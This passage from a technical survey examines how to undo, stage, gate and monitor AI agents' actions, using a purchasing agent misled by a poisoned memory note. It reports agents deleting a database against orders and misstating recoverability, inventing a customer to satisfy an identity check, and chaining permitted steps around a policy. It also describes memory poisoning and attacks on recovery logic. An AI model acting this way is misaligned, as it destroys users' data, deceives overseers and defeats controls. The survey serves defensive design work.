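| Pay an invoice | Irreversible | The company may be able to cancel until the bank executes the payment |

The backup has to be independent of the agent. If the agent's password also gives access to the backups, the same mistake or attack can delete both the original data and the backups. Somebody also has to test whether the data can be restored from the backup, rather than rely on the agent's claim that it can.

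In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software hosting company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. No attacker was involved. The agent's wrong answer could have led him to give up on recoverable data. The opposite error, saying that a permanent deletion can be undone, could encourage someone to approve it.

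Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that takes some of these circumstances into account. A person first writes down which tools reverse which others, and under what conditions. Before the agent changes anything, the gate looks for a sequence of undo steps and gives each a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse receives *w*, the author's confidence in the entry. If the inverse depends on a condition, such as an order not having shipped, it scores *w* only when current records satisfy the condition, and 0 otherwise. A compensation receives

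*w* × (1 − loss)

where the loss is a number chosen in advance for, say, a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions receive 0. The score of the whole sequence is its lowest step score, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. With *w* = 0.95, an order with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.665 and does not. Taking the lowest score also means that ten orders with a loss of 0.1 score the same as one, although the company would pay ten cancellation fees.

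Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. The gate improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the gate blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods, though customers may well have wanted many of those returns.

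In one of their control tests, they removed every undo relation that applied to the airline's tools, so the gate refused nearly all changes. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of relations. The gain may therefore come from stopping a weak model from acting, rather than from sorting actions by whether they can be undone. The scores cannot settle this because they measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. A gate like this would refuse every payment by the purchasing agent, so the classification is more useful for deciding which actions need an extra control than for deciding which to forbid.

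### Sagas and their use in agents

Databases often protect a group of changes by making all of them or none. This works badly for business processes that last for hours and involve several companies. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long process into steps and pairs each step *T* with a compensating step *C*. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

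*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

The agent should undo its most recent steps first because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If it booked transport for an order, it should cancel the transport before the order, while the order number is still valid.

A programmer can write these pairs in advance when the steps are fixed. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person or a program has to work out the compensation for a sequence that no one planned. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses a language model for this. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026), the model writes a plan, a person checks it, and the model turns it into code with a compensation for each step. If a step fails, the code runs the compensations in reverse. The model also chooses the compensating tools and their inputs, so an error by the model can affect the recovery as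 well as the task.

STRATUS applies the idea to agents that repair faults in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, it divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. Whether it keeps the changes depends on a measure of the fault's severity, and an undo agent can reverse them using a list of executed actions. This helps when a repair makes an outage worse. It would not help with the false payment, because that leaves every server running normally.

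RAC handles recovery outside the model's reasoning, using ordinary software that records every tool call in a permanent log. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the error seems temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order and runs a compensating action for each completed call. Developers can specify the compensating tool for each tool, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`, or let a model identify it. After the rollback, RAC sends the agent a report of what happened.

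Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two versions of a plain agent, one of which had instructions and examples for recovering from failures. They could not run the published SagaLLM code, so they repaired it, and their results may not represent the original. On standard customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 45 to 90 per cent for the plain agent. Declining a task without leaving side effects also counted as success.

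The harder tests introduced failures that the task description had not mentioned. In the third test below, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Each model had three runs per test, and each cell gives the number of successes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, then for GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
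|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third booking always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The booking task is the closest to a failed purchase, and no method succeeded at it with the stronger model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC made 15 compensating calls in a task that needed two. On the task with permanent machine failures, run without the usual limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it failed. Three runs per cell are too few to rank the methods, and the paper reports RAC's result on one of the easier tasks as three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another. The tests do show that a compensation for every step does not ensure a clean recovery.

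RAC also has a serious gap in that it treats a tool as having no side effects whenever it finds no compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error every time would stop harmless operations, such as printing a line of text. But the rule also applies to a payment tool with no refund function, so a company using RAC would have to list its irreversible tools separately and block them or require approval.

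All of these systems also start recovery when something visibly goes wrong. They suit accidents better than attacks, because a payment to a thief returns a success message, so it would not trigger recovery.

### Saving what an undo will need

Some actions can be undone only if the system prepares for it beforehand. After an agent deletes a database, for example, no later command can restore the rows unless the system saved a copy first. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides every tool that changes something into three parts. The first runs just before the change and saves whatever the undo would need, such as a copy of the database. The second makes the change. The third is a script that restores the earlier state from the saved material.

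In a test on 71 cloud-maintenance tasks, a separate agent built 25 tools as the need arose. Twelve of them could change something, and the agent found a working inverse for all 12. Inverses are easier to find for cloud settings, because restoring the previous setting usually undoes a change. Lyu and colleagues accept that sending mail and making payments have no inverse, so they mark these tools as unrecoverable and hold back calls to them.

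CoAgent's main purpose is to let several agents work on the same system at once, which makes actions harder to undo. Suppose the purchasing agent saves a copy of a supplier's record and then changes the delivery address. A second agent then corrects the phone number in that record. If the purchasing agent undoes its change by restoring the saved copy, it also erases the correction.

Lyu and colleagues measured a similar accident on a live cluster, a group of machines that run an online service together. One agent had to repair three services running a faulty software version, and another had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the version number after 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, before the first agent repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive real users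 at the next release.

CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. If a change arrives late, CoAgent undoes the changes that should come after it, makes the late change, and reapplies the others. If another agent changes a value that an agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the agent that read it, and that agent decides which parts of its work to redo.

The researchers ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of runs ended in a correct state. With CoAgent, the work finished 1.4 times as fast as running one agent after the other, but correctness was about five percentage points lower. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The correctness proof assumes that agents judge this correctly and that every change goes through CoAgent's tools, so it does not cover an employee who edits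 the register directly.

CoAgent offers the purchasing agent less protection against a poisoned note. It holds an unrecoverable call only until the agents earlier in the order have finished, so an agent working alone could pay at once. It also deletes the records it saves for undoing actions when the agent's session ends, so they can't be used to reverse the effects of a false note discovered three weeks later.

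### Staging effects until the whole task has passed a check

Staging means preparing an action without letting it take effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a whole task. When the agent edits or deletes files, Cordon makes the changes in a separate copy, called shadow state, where only the agent can read them. Cordon holds emails, payments and other external actions in an outbox.

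Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end of the task, it checks this record together with the staged changes, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. It publishes the files and releases the outbox only if the whole task passes. Otherwise, it discards both.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that are not visible in any single call. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to coworkers. Each step is normal, but the message may include the key. In another, a cleanup command stays inside its allowed folder but would delete far more files than the policy permits. Cordon counts the staged deletions and abandons the task while the files still exist.

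The test of Cordon used 45 workflows, each of which led to an action that violated policy. Without protection, all 45 actions took effect, and Cordon stopped all of them. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Each workflow was tested against only one of these other defences, so the results do not show how well a company using several of them would be protected. The five kinds of risk tested did not include a false fact that sends a payment to the wrong place.

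Staging also made local recovery more complete. In 15 trials of failed tasks, Cordon restored the files in about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. The usual reset command in Git, a tool that keeps versions of files, typically left 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. When a command that removes leftover files was added, the agent could continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

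Whether an agent can work this way depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues argue that many live systems have no private copy to stage changes in, and that an agent often must see the effect of one action before choosing the next. The purchasing agent's supplier, for example, may issue an order number only after accepting the order, and the payment may need that number. The company would then have to release the order first and stage the payment separately, so it could not check the whole purchase at once.

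### A purchase that fails halfway

Suppose the purchasing agent has to buy pumps for €5,000 while the false note about account 222 is in its memory. Its plan has five steps:

1. Read the supplier's terms (read-only).
2. Reserve €5,000 in the company's budget system (exactly reversible).
3. Place the order (compensable, with a €100 cancellation fee).
4. Pay a €1,000 deposit to account 222 (irreversible once the thief has withdrawn it).
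5. Book a carrier (compensable).

No carrier is available, so the last step fails. A saga then requests a refund of the deposit, cancels the order and releases the budget. The failed purchase would cost €100 if the real supplier had received the deposit and refunded it, but it costs €1,100 because the thief refunds nothing. With RAC, if nobody has registered a refund tool and the model does not find one, the rollback treats the deposit as harmless and moves on to cancelling the order.

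In this example, changing the order of the steps limits the loss more than any of the recovery software does. If the agent books the carrier before it pays the deposit, any refusal by the carrier comes while the money is still in the company's account, and cancelling the order costs €100. This works for any plan in which the irreversible step can come last. It does not limit the damage from the poisoned note, because the agent still pays the thief when a carrier is available.

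Cordon would hold the order, deposit and carrier booking in the outbox. It would also keep the budget reservation in shadow state if it can stage changes to the budget system. If the policy requires the account number to match the supplier register, the task would fail the check, and Cordon would discard everything before the company paid any money.

If the policy instead accepts the agent's memory as a source of account numbers, the task passes. Cordon releases the three external actions, and the company learns only afterwards that no carrier is available. By then the order and the deposit may have gone out, in which case the company again loses €1,100. Cordon can publish its local files all together or not at all, but it cannot make three outside companies all accept or all refuse. A company that stages its purchases therefore still needs compensations and should still release the deposit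 last.

### Lost replies, copied data and poisoned inputs

A task can also stop between steps. Suppose the agent sends the deposit, but the connection breaks before a reply arrives. If the software retries, the company may pay twice, and if it does nothing, the supplier may receive no money. Lyu and colleagues distinguish instructions that set a value, which are harmless to repeat, from instructions that create something, which produce a duplicate when repeated. RAC retries errors that look temporary, so it needs some protection against double payments.

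A common remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Cordon gives one to each entry in its outbox. After a crash, it does not resend an action that may already have been sent unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If a crash interrupts a running command and the records show only part of what it did, Cordon flags the command for manual review. This is sensible, but someone has to be available to read the records and contact the receiving service, such as a bank.

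Information that has left the company is harder to deal with. If a poisoned note makes the agent email the customer list to an outsider, a second email asking the recipient to delete it doesn't undo the leak, because the recipient may have copied the list within seconds. *Revisable by Design* classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can write a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave a wrong delivery date, but a correction is useless once a customer list has leaked. Whether an email is compensable depends on what it contains and who receives it, so a company should treat any message that sends confidential data to a new recipient as irreversible.

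Poisoned data can also pass the final check. Chen and colleagues list nine conditions that a task must meet before release. One is that secret information must not reach unauthorised recipients, and another is that untrusted input must not justify sensitive changes to local files. None expressly covers an untrusted note that determines where an external payment goes, so the company's own policy would have to cover that case.

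The check also requires a record that the note is untrusted. Cordon opens a new transaction for each task, so it can trace the payment back only to the agent's memory unless the memory store has recorded where the note came from.

An attacker might also exploit the recovery software. RAC can ask a model to interpret errors and suggest an alternative tool. A hostile website could return an error message written to influence that suggestion, or cause errors so that the agent cancels genuine orders. The tests of RAC used only accidental failures, so they don't show how it would respond to such attacks.

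### What a delay costs and what it can prevent

If nobody can reverse a payment, the remaining option is to wait before making it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action. The system can pause, refer the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what has already happened.

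A delay prevents a loss only if someone or something uses the time to find the mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong, *q* the probability that a check during the delay discovers this, and *L* the loss. The delay then saves on average

*p* × *q* × *L*

per payment. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to a thief, the check finds half of these, and the average loss is €20,000. The saving is €1 per payment, so a check that takes €5 of staff time is not worth making every time. But if one in 200 payments to a previously unused account is fraudulent, the saving on those payments is €50. The company should delay them and let the others through.

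If nobody checks anything, *q* is close to zero and the delay is almost useless. In the purchasing example, the real supplier is the most likely to notice but will complain only after the due date, so a one-day delay would end before anyone noticed. It is better to defer the payment until a specific condition is met, such as the bank confirming that the account belongs to the supplier.

### Approvers who read the agent's explanation

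Approval by a person also takes time. In one setting of Cordon's tests, every request for approval was granted. Each of the 45 workflows included one request, and the average duration rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. A preset policy granted these approvals, so the figures leave out the time a manager would need to read the request or phone the supplier. Refusing every risky action instead reduced the average to 23.6 seconds, because the tasks ended early. All 45 workflows contained a violation, so the test does not show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary purchases.

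A greater difficulty is that the approver may check a request against the same poisoned memory that produced it. The agent might write, "Pay €20,000 to account 222. The supplier changed banks, according to our records." The manager opens the records and finds a note that agrees, but the agent wrote that note, and both the note and the request are based on the thief's web page.

Adding a second manager helps less if both managers rely on the same note, because the second is likely to miss the same false payments as the first. If their errors were independent and each missed one false payment in ten, only one in 100 would get past both. Limiting an approval to one account and one amount, as in TMA-NM, does not ensure that the account number is correct.

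The software can also misread what a person has approved. One version of POLAR's gate searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and lets the blocked action through if it finds one. Kang and colleagues say they have not validated this search and are particularly unsure about negation in other languages. A "yes" to an earlier, harmless question might be enough to release the action, and an attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to ask such a question.

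For a large payment to a new account, the simplest independent check is a phone call to the supplier. The caller should take the phone number from the supplier register, because a thief who can plant a false account number in the agent's notes can also plant a false phone number.

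## Checking each tool call against rules before it runs

Classing a payment as irreversible only helps if software intercepts the payment call and applies the stricter check. The runtime monitor does this, and it must act after the model produces the call and before the tool runs.

### How a monitor intercepts a call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind that works with 14 common agent frameworks. Code added to the agent's client software picks out each tool call in the model's response, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server, and suspends the agent. The server collects the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as a database query with a second, destructive command attached. It then applies the company's own policies and returns "allow", "block" or "pending".

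A pending call waits for a person to review it, and that person sees the full arguments and the risks the software found. The agent cannot run another tool or query the model while it waits. The wait ends after five minutes, so the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. Refusing the call is the safer default for an irreversible payment.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an "or" condition. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes a second or more to respond. But the attacks were all of known types. A payment to account 222 matches none of the patterns, so the company has to write its own rule for it.

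AEGIS also checks only the calls that pass through the modified client. A purchasing agent that can run code might contact the bank's server directly if it can find the password. The company can prevent this by keeping the password on the monitor's server, so that the bank rejects payments that bypass the check. The monitor must then send exactly the call it checked, because changing the account number afterward would make the check useless.

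### A rule for the purchasing agent

Let pay(*i*, *a*, *m*) be a tool call that pays the amount *m* for invoice *i* to account *a*. The guarantee the company wants then becomes a short rule:

for every call pay(*i*, *a*, *m*): *a* = Register(Supplier(*i*)) or Approved(*i*, *a*, *m*)

Supplier(*i*) is the supplier that the accounts system lists as the issuer of invoice *i*, and Register gives that supplier's registered account. Approved is true if an authorised employee has approved exactly this invoice, account and amount. The monitor has to look up all three itself. If it took the supplier's name from the tool call, a dishonest supplier with a registered account could collect the payment for another supplier's invoice.

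Suppose the register lists account 111 and the agent tries to pay €20,000 to account 222. The payment meets neither condition of the rule, because account 222 is not the listed account and nobody has approved the payment. The monitor therefore holds the call until an employee decides whether to approve it.

To stop duplicate payments, the company needs a second rule:

for every call pay(*i*, *a*, *m*): no earlier payment for invoice *i* has succeeded

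The monitor can check the first rule using the current call and the company's records. Checking the second also requires a reliable history of earlier calls, and not every rule language can express conditions on that history.

### Rules for single calls and for sequences

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In its example, when an agent is about to make a bank transfer, the software asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. Replacing "family member" with "registered account" would give the first purchasing rule. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a language model re-examine the plan. Re-examination is a poor choice for payments, because the model may rely on the same poisoned note.

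Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars. It stopped more than 90 per cent of the unsafe code, every hazardous action in ten categories of robot task and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios, with delays of milliseconds. They then had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write the rules. For robots, about 96 per cent of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. They caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Writing a complete set of rules therefore seems to be harder than enforcing them.

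*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system designed to enforce rules about the sequence of tool calls. Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call, with its inputs, its output and the relevant company records at that moment. A developer can require, for example, that the agent look up a customer before opening an order, and that the order belong to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas. It then checks each proposed call with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to see whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with the call added.

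If a tool call would break a rule, Agent-C does not let it run, and the model has to produce another. When Agent-C can access the model's word probabilities, it can discard just the faulty part of the call and regenerate from there. Commercial providers do not expose all these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C requests the whole call again. After a set number of failures, the model gets an error message instead of a tool result.

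One test policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, which compares the requested method with the one on record for the order, the agent refused and referred the customer to a person. The first purchasing rule relies on the same kind of comparison.

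Kamath and colleagues ran these tests on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. With Agent-C, the share of runs that complied with policy rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so these figures exclude tasks that the unguarded agents finished by breaking a rule. The guarded agents may therefore not have finished more tasks in total.

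### Policies verified before use

A rule can be right in the company's handbook and wrong in the monitor's code. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, address this by having a language model turn a plain-language request into a short program, the policy function, together with the conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, runs automatic tests, and then uses a program verifier called Nagini to try to prove

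{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

This means that if the condition *C*_pre holds before the function *p* runs, *C*_post holds afterwards. For the purchasing agent, *C*_post could require that *p* returns "allow" only if the account matches the register or an approval exists. The verifier could find a mistake in the code, such as an "and" that should be "or" or a missing case, but not a mistake in *C*_post, which a language model also wrote. Miculicich and colleagues therefore want a person to check the conditions.

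The proof also assumes that the function's inputs are correct. In VeriGuard, another language model fills in those inputs at runtime after reading the agent's prompt and output. If it enters account 111 when the tool call has 222, even a fully verified function will approve the payment. The company can avoid this by having ordinary code copy the account number directly from the tool call.

The tests used a benchmark of attacks on agents in ten settings, including finance and commerce. Without a defence, memory poisoning succeeded in 2.8 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, it never succeeded. But a simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether an action complied with the policy, also reduced the rate to zero. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The benchmark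 was apparently too easy for the tests to show what the proof contributes.

VeriGuard did better than the simple guardrail at letting agents finish their work. With Claude Sonnet 4, agents under attack completed 85 per cent of their tasks with VeriGuard and 68 per cent with the guardrail. Part of the reason may be how VeriGuard responds to a violation, which Miculicich and colleagues tested separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging over four kinds of attack:

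| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and also block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

The check should both block the call and explain why, because an agent that receives only an explanation can still go ahead. When a call is blocked without an explanation, many tasks fail because the agent gets no result and has to guess the reason. For the purchasing agent, the refusal could include the reason (the account differs from the register) and the next step (an employee must approve it). It should not include instructions for the agent to satisfy the rule by itself.

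### Looking ahead with predictions and verified plans

A monitor that checks one call at a time may block an action only after earlier ones have caused trouble. If the company requires the agent to book a carrier before paying a deposit, the monitor will stop a premature deposit, but the agent may already have placed an order that costs €100 to cancel.

*ProbGuard* (2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, tries to predict violations from past runs. It reduces the agent's situation to a small number of states and models its behaviour as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The risk in a state *s* is then the average of the risks in the states that may follow:

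Risk(*s*) = Σ P(*s* → *s′*) × Risk(*s′*), summed over all next states *s′*

The risk is 1 in a state that violates a rule and 0 in a safe final state. Suppose that in past runs where the purchasing agent changed a supplier's bank details, it went on to make a payment 30 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of those payments broke a rule and all other runs ended safely, the risk just after the change is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor would step in then, before the agent attempts a payment.

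*ProbGuard* reports improved safety for robots and self-driving cars without reduced task performance. Prediction is most useful there because a car cannot stop instantly. A payment can be delayed, so the purchasing agent gains less from an early warning. The risk estimate also depends on what the states record. If they record whether the account matches the register, the simple rule already catches a mismatch. Otherwise, the thief's invoice is in the same state as thousands of genuine ones and gets the same low risk estimate.

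He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent write a plan and verify it before any tool runs. The plan is a chart of steps in which each arrow is a tool call with a condition attached. A program verifier called Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that every path through the plan obeys the rules, and that the agent cannot get stuck. For the last of these, it works out a formula Σ(*s*) for everything that can be true at step *s* and checks that

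Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ or *g*₂ or … or *g*ₙ)

where the *g*s are the conditions on the arrows leaving that step. In one example, the plan cancels a flight reservation without first confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it. Dafny finds the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model gets the error message and tries again. A purchasing plan that pays the deposit before booking the carrier would fail in the same way, before the agent had ordered anything.

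The planner gets up to eight retries. If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified one. The agent may also depart from its plan. Soteria therefore has a separate monitor that checks each tool call against the rules during operation.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, and the monitor's rules held in every run. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

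| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and commands (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The zero violations show that the monitor works, but they can't show that the rules capture the whole policy, because the researchers scored the runs with the same rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

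Verification also accounts for only part of the gain in completed tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 34 per cent without a violation when it had no guardrail. An unverified plan raised this to 44 per cent, verifying the plan to 46, adding reusable sub-plans to 50 and adding the runtime monitor to 60. There were 50 tasks, so the two-point gain from verification is one task. Verified plans still led to 12 violations before the researchers added the monitor, so the guarantee comes from the monitor.

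In five runs with only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8 per cent of the airline tasks and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as the unguarded agent, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. For a company that pays invoices in the same few steps every day, one plan that a person has reviewed would probably be enough.

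### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however well somebody writes them. Fred Schneider set out the basic limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor watches a single run of a program and can only stop it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules whose violation shows at a definite point in a run. Write *P*(*σ*) for "the run *σ* obeys the rule". The rule is a safety property if

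not *P*(*σ*) ⇒ there is a finite beginning *τ* of *σ* such that not *P*(*τρ*) for every continuation *ρ*

Every run that breaks a rule of this kind does so at a specific moment, and nothing that happens later can make the run compliant again. "Never pay an unlisted account" is such a rule because the payment itself breaks it. The monitor can refuse the call before the payment happens.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation to the supplier" is a liveness property, a rule that requires something to happen eventually. The confirmation might still come after any payment, so the monitor never has a reason to stop the run. Adding a one-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but stopping the agent after an hour doesn't send the confirmation. Basin and colleagues formalized this limit in 2013 by distinguishing events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe,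 such as the passing of time.

Agent-C has the same limit. Its language includes rules such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". If the model ends the session with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the ending as an error, but it cannot make the model produce the missing call. Soteria requires every successful path through a fully verified plan to include such follow-up steps. Its monitor checks again when the task ends, but by then it can only report an omission.

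Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed "edit automata", monitors that can also suppress an agent's actions and insert their own. Such a monitor could send the confirmation itself, or hold actions back and release them together later, as Cordon does with its outbox. The theory assumes that the agent can carry on without the real results of the suppressed actions. That assumption fails for the purchasing agent whenever the deposit needs the supplier's order number.

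To prevent an irreversible action, the monitor must also be able to evaluate the rule before the call. Soteria's monitor checks some rules only after the tool has returned, because they depend on the tool's result. For example, a company could require that the bank's confirmation name the right supplier, but the confirmation arrives after the money has left.

### Rules about influence

"Never pay because of a poisoned note" looks like a stricter version of "never pay an unlisted account", but it is a different kind of rule. Let *A*(*x*, *n*) be the payments the agent makes when it receives the inputs *x* and has the note *n* in memory. The note has no influence if

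*A*(*x*, *n*) = *A*(*x*, no note)

This equation compares two runs, only one of which takes place. Suppose the agent retrieves a poisoned note and then pays a genuine invoice to account 111. The record shows the note and the payment, but not whether the agent would have paid on the same day without the note. Schneider observed that information-flow rules are not properties of single runs, so no monitor of the kind he described can enforce them exactly. He and Michael Clarkson later named such rules hyperproperties.

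The company could run the agent a second time without the note, in a test environment with no access to money. But it would have to know which note to leave out. A language model's output can also vary from run to run, so a single difference between the two runs would be weak evidence that the note caused it, and rerunning the agent many times on every invoice with different notes removed would be expensive.

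Origin tracking replaces the rule about influence with one that a monitor can check in a single run, where any violation occurs at a definite point: no payment may go to an account number labelled untrusted without the confirmation or approval that TMA-NM requires. If the labels cover everything that might have influenced the number, the new rule is cautious, because it stops every payment whose account number depended on a poisoned note, along with many that the note did not affect. If the software assigns labels by matching text, as in Louck's largest test, it can miss some influence, and the rule is no longer cautious.

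Soteria's rules about where a value comes from require a trusted source but don't exclude untrusted ones. For example, one rule requires the amount of a refund to depend on an earlier lookup of the reservation. An amount calculated from both the reservation and a poisoned note would satisfy that rule.

The register rule avoids the problem for account numbers, because a payment to account 111 goes to the right place whatever made the agent choose it. But a poisoned note can still influence the agent in other ways. For example, it might state that a supplier's invoices are on hold, and the agent would then not pay them. The monitor would have no payment call to check, so the company needs a separate report of overdue invoices.

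### Calls that satisfy every rule and are still wrong

An agent can get round a rule through a series of steps that are each allowed. In one of the airline tasks that He and colleagues used to test Soteria, the policy allows a customer to cancel a business-class ticket at any time before flying. An unguarded agent, asked to cancel two reservations, upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled both. They call the upgrade an unintended workaround, and also count a violation because the agent never confirmed that the passenger had not flown. But an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again, made that check and then cancelled would satisfy both cancellation rules in their list and still produce the result the policy was meant to prevent.

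The purchasing rules have a similar gap, because neither checks the amount against the invoice. The company can add a rule that does once somebody thinks of it.

Deriving the rules automatically does not remove the difficulty. In *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), a language model turns the user's instruction into logical conditions and a list of risky patterns, and a logic program checks each action against them. On 144 simulated tasks, the share with a failure fell from 77 to 39 per cent. An instruction such as "pay this invoice" does not mention supplier registers, so rules derived from it could easily omit the essential check against the register.

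Even a complete set of rules can fail when the information it checks is false. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who did not want to give identifying details. The agent called the identification tool with an invented customer, John Doe with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A rule requiring the agent to identify the customer first would have been satisfied, because the trace contained the required call. Likewise, once a deceived clerk has entered account 222 in the supplier register, the first purchasing rule permits the payment to the thief.

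Sah and colleagues suggest a gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. It would have rejected the invented customer, but it would accept account 222 if the agent retrieved its notes with a memory tool, because the number would then be in an earlier tool result. The gate shows that the agent did not make the number up, which is not enough to justify a payment.

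### What blocking costs

*The Verifier Tax* gives the most pessimistic account among these studies of what happens after an action is blocked. It covers 2,970 runs on τ-bench with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded versions, the same model also served as the verifier, judging each proposed action and explaining its rejections. For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of non-compliant proposals. Yet the share of tasks completed without a violation stayed below 5 per cent in all but one setting, where it was 5.3 per cent.

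The next table compares agents with no verifier and agents whose verifier had the policy rules in its prompt:

| Model and tasks | Safe completion: no verifier | with verifier | Unsafe completion: no verifier | with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
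| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Safe completion was just as rare without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures. These models could hardly ever complete a task without breaking the rules.

The interception rate is also hard to reconcile with the table. If the verifier had stopped 94 per cent of all violations, unsafe completions by GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks should have fallen sharply, but they fell only from 21.2 to 20.9 per cent. The two figures probably count different things. An audit script found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 per cent of that model's retail runs, and the verifier seems not to have blocked most of them. The software also overrode the verifier after three rejections by accepting the agent's last proposal, but this happened in only 28 runs.

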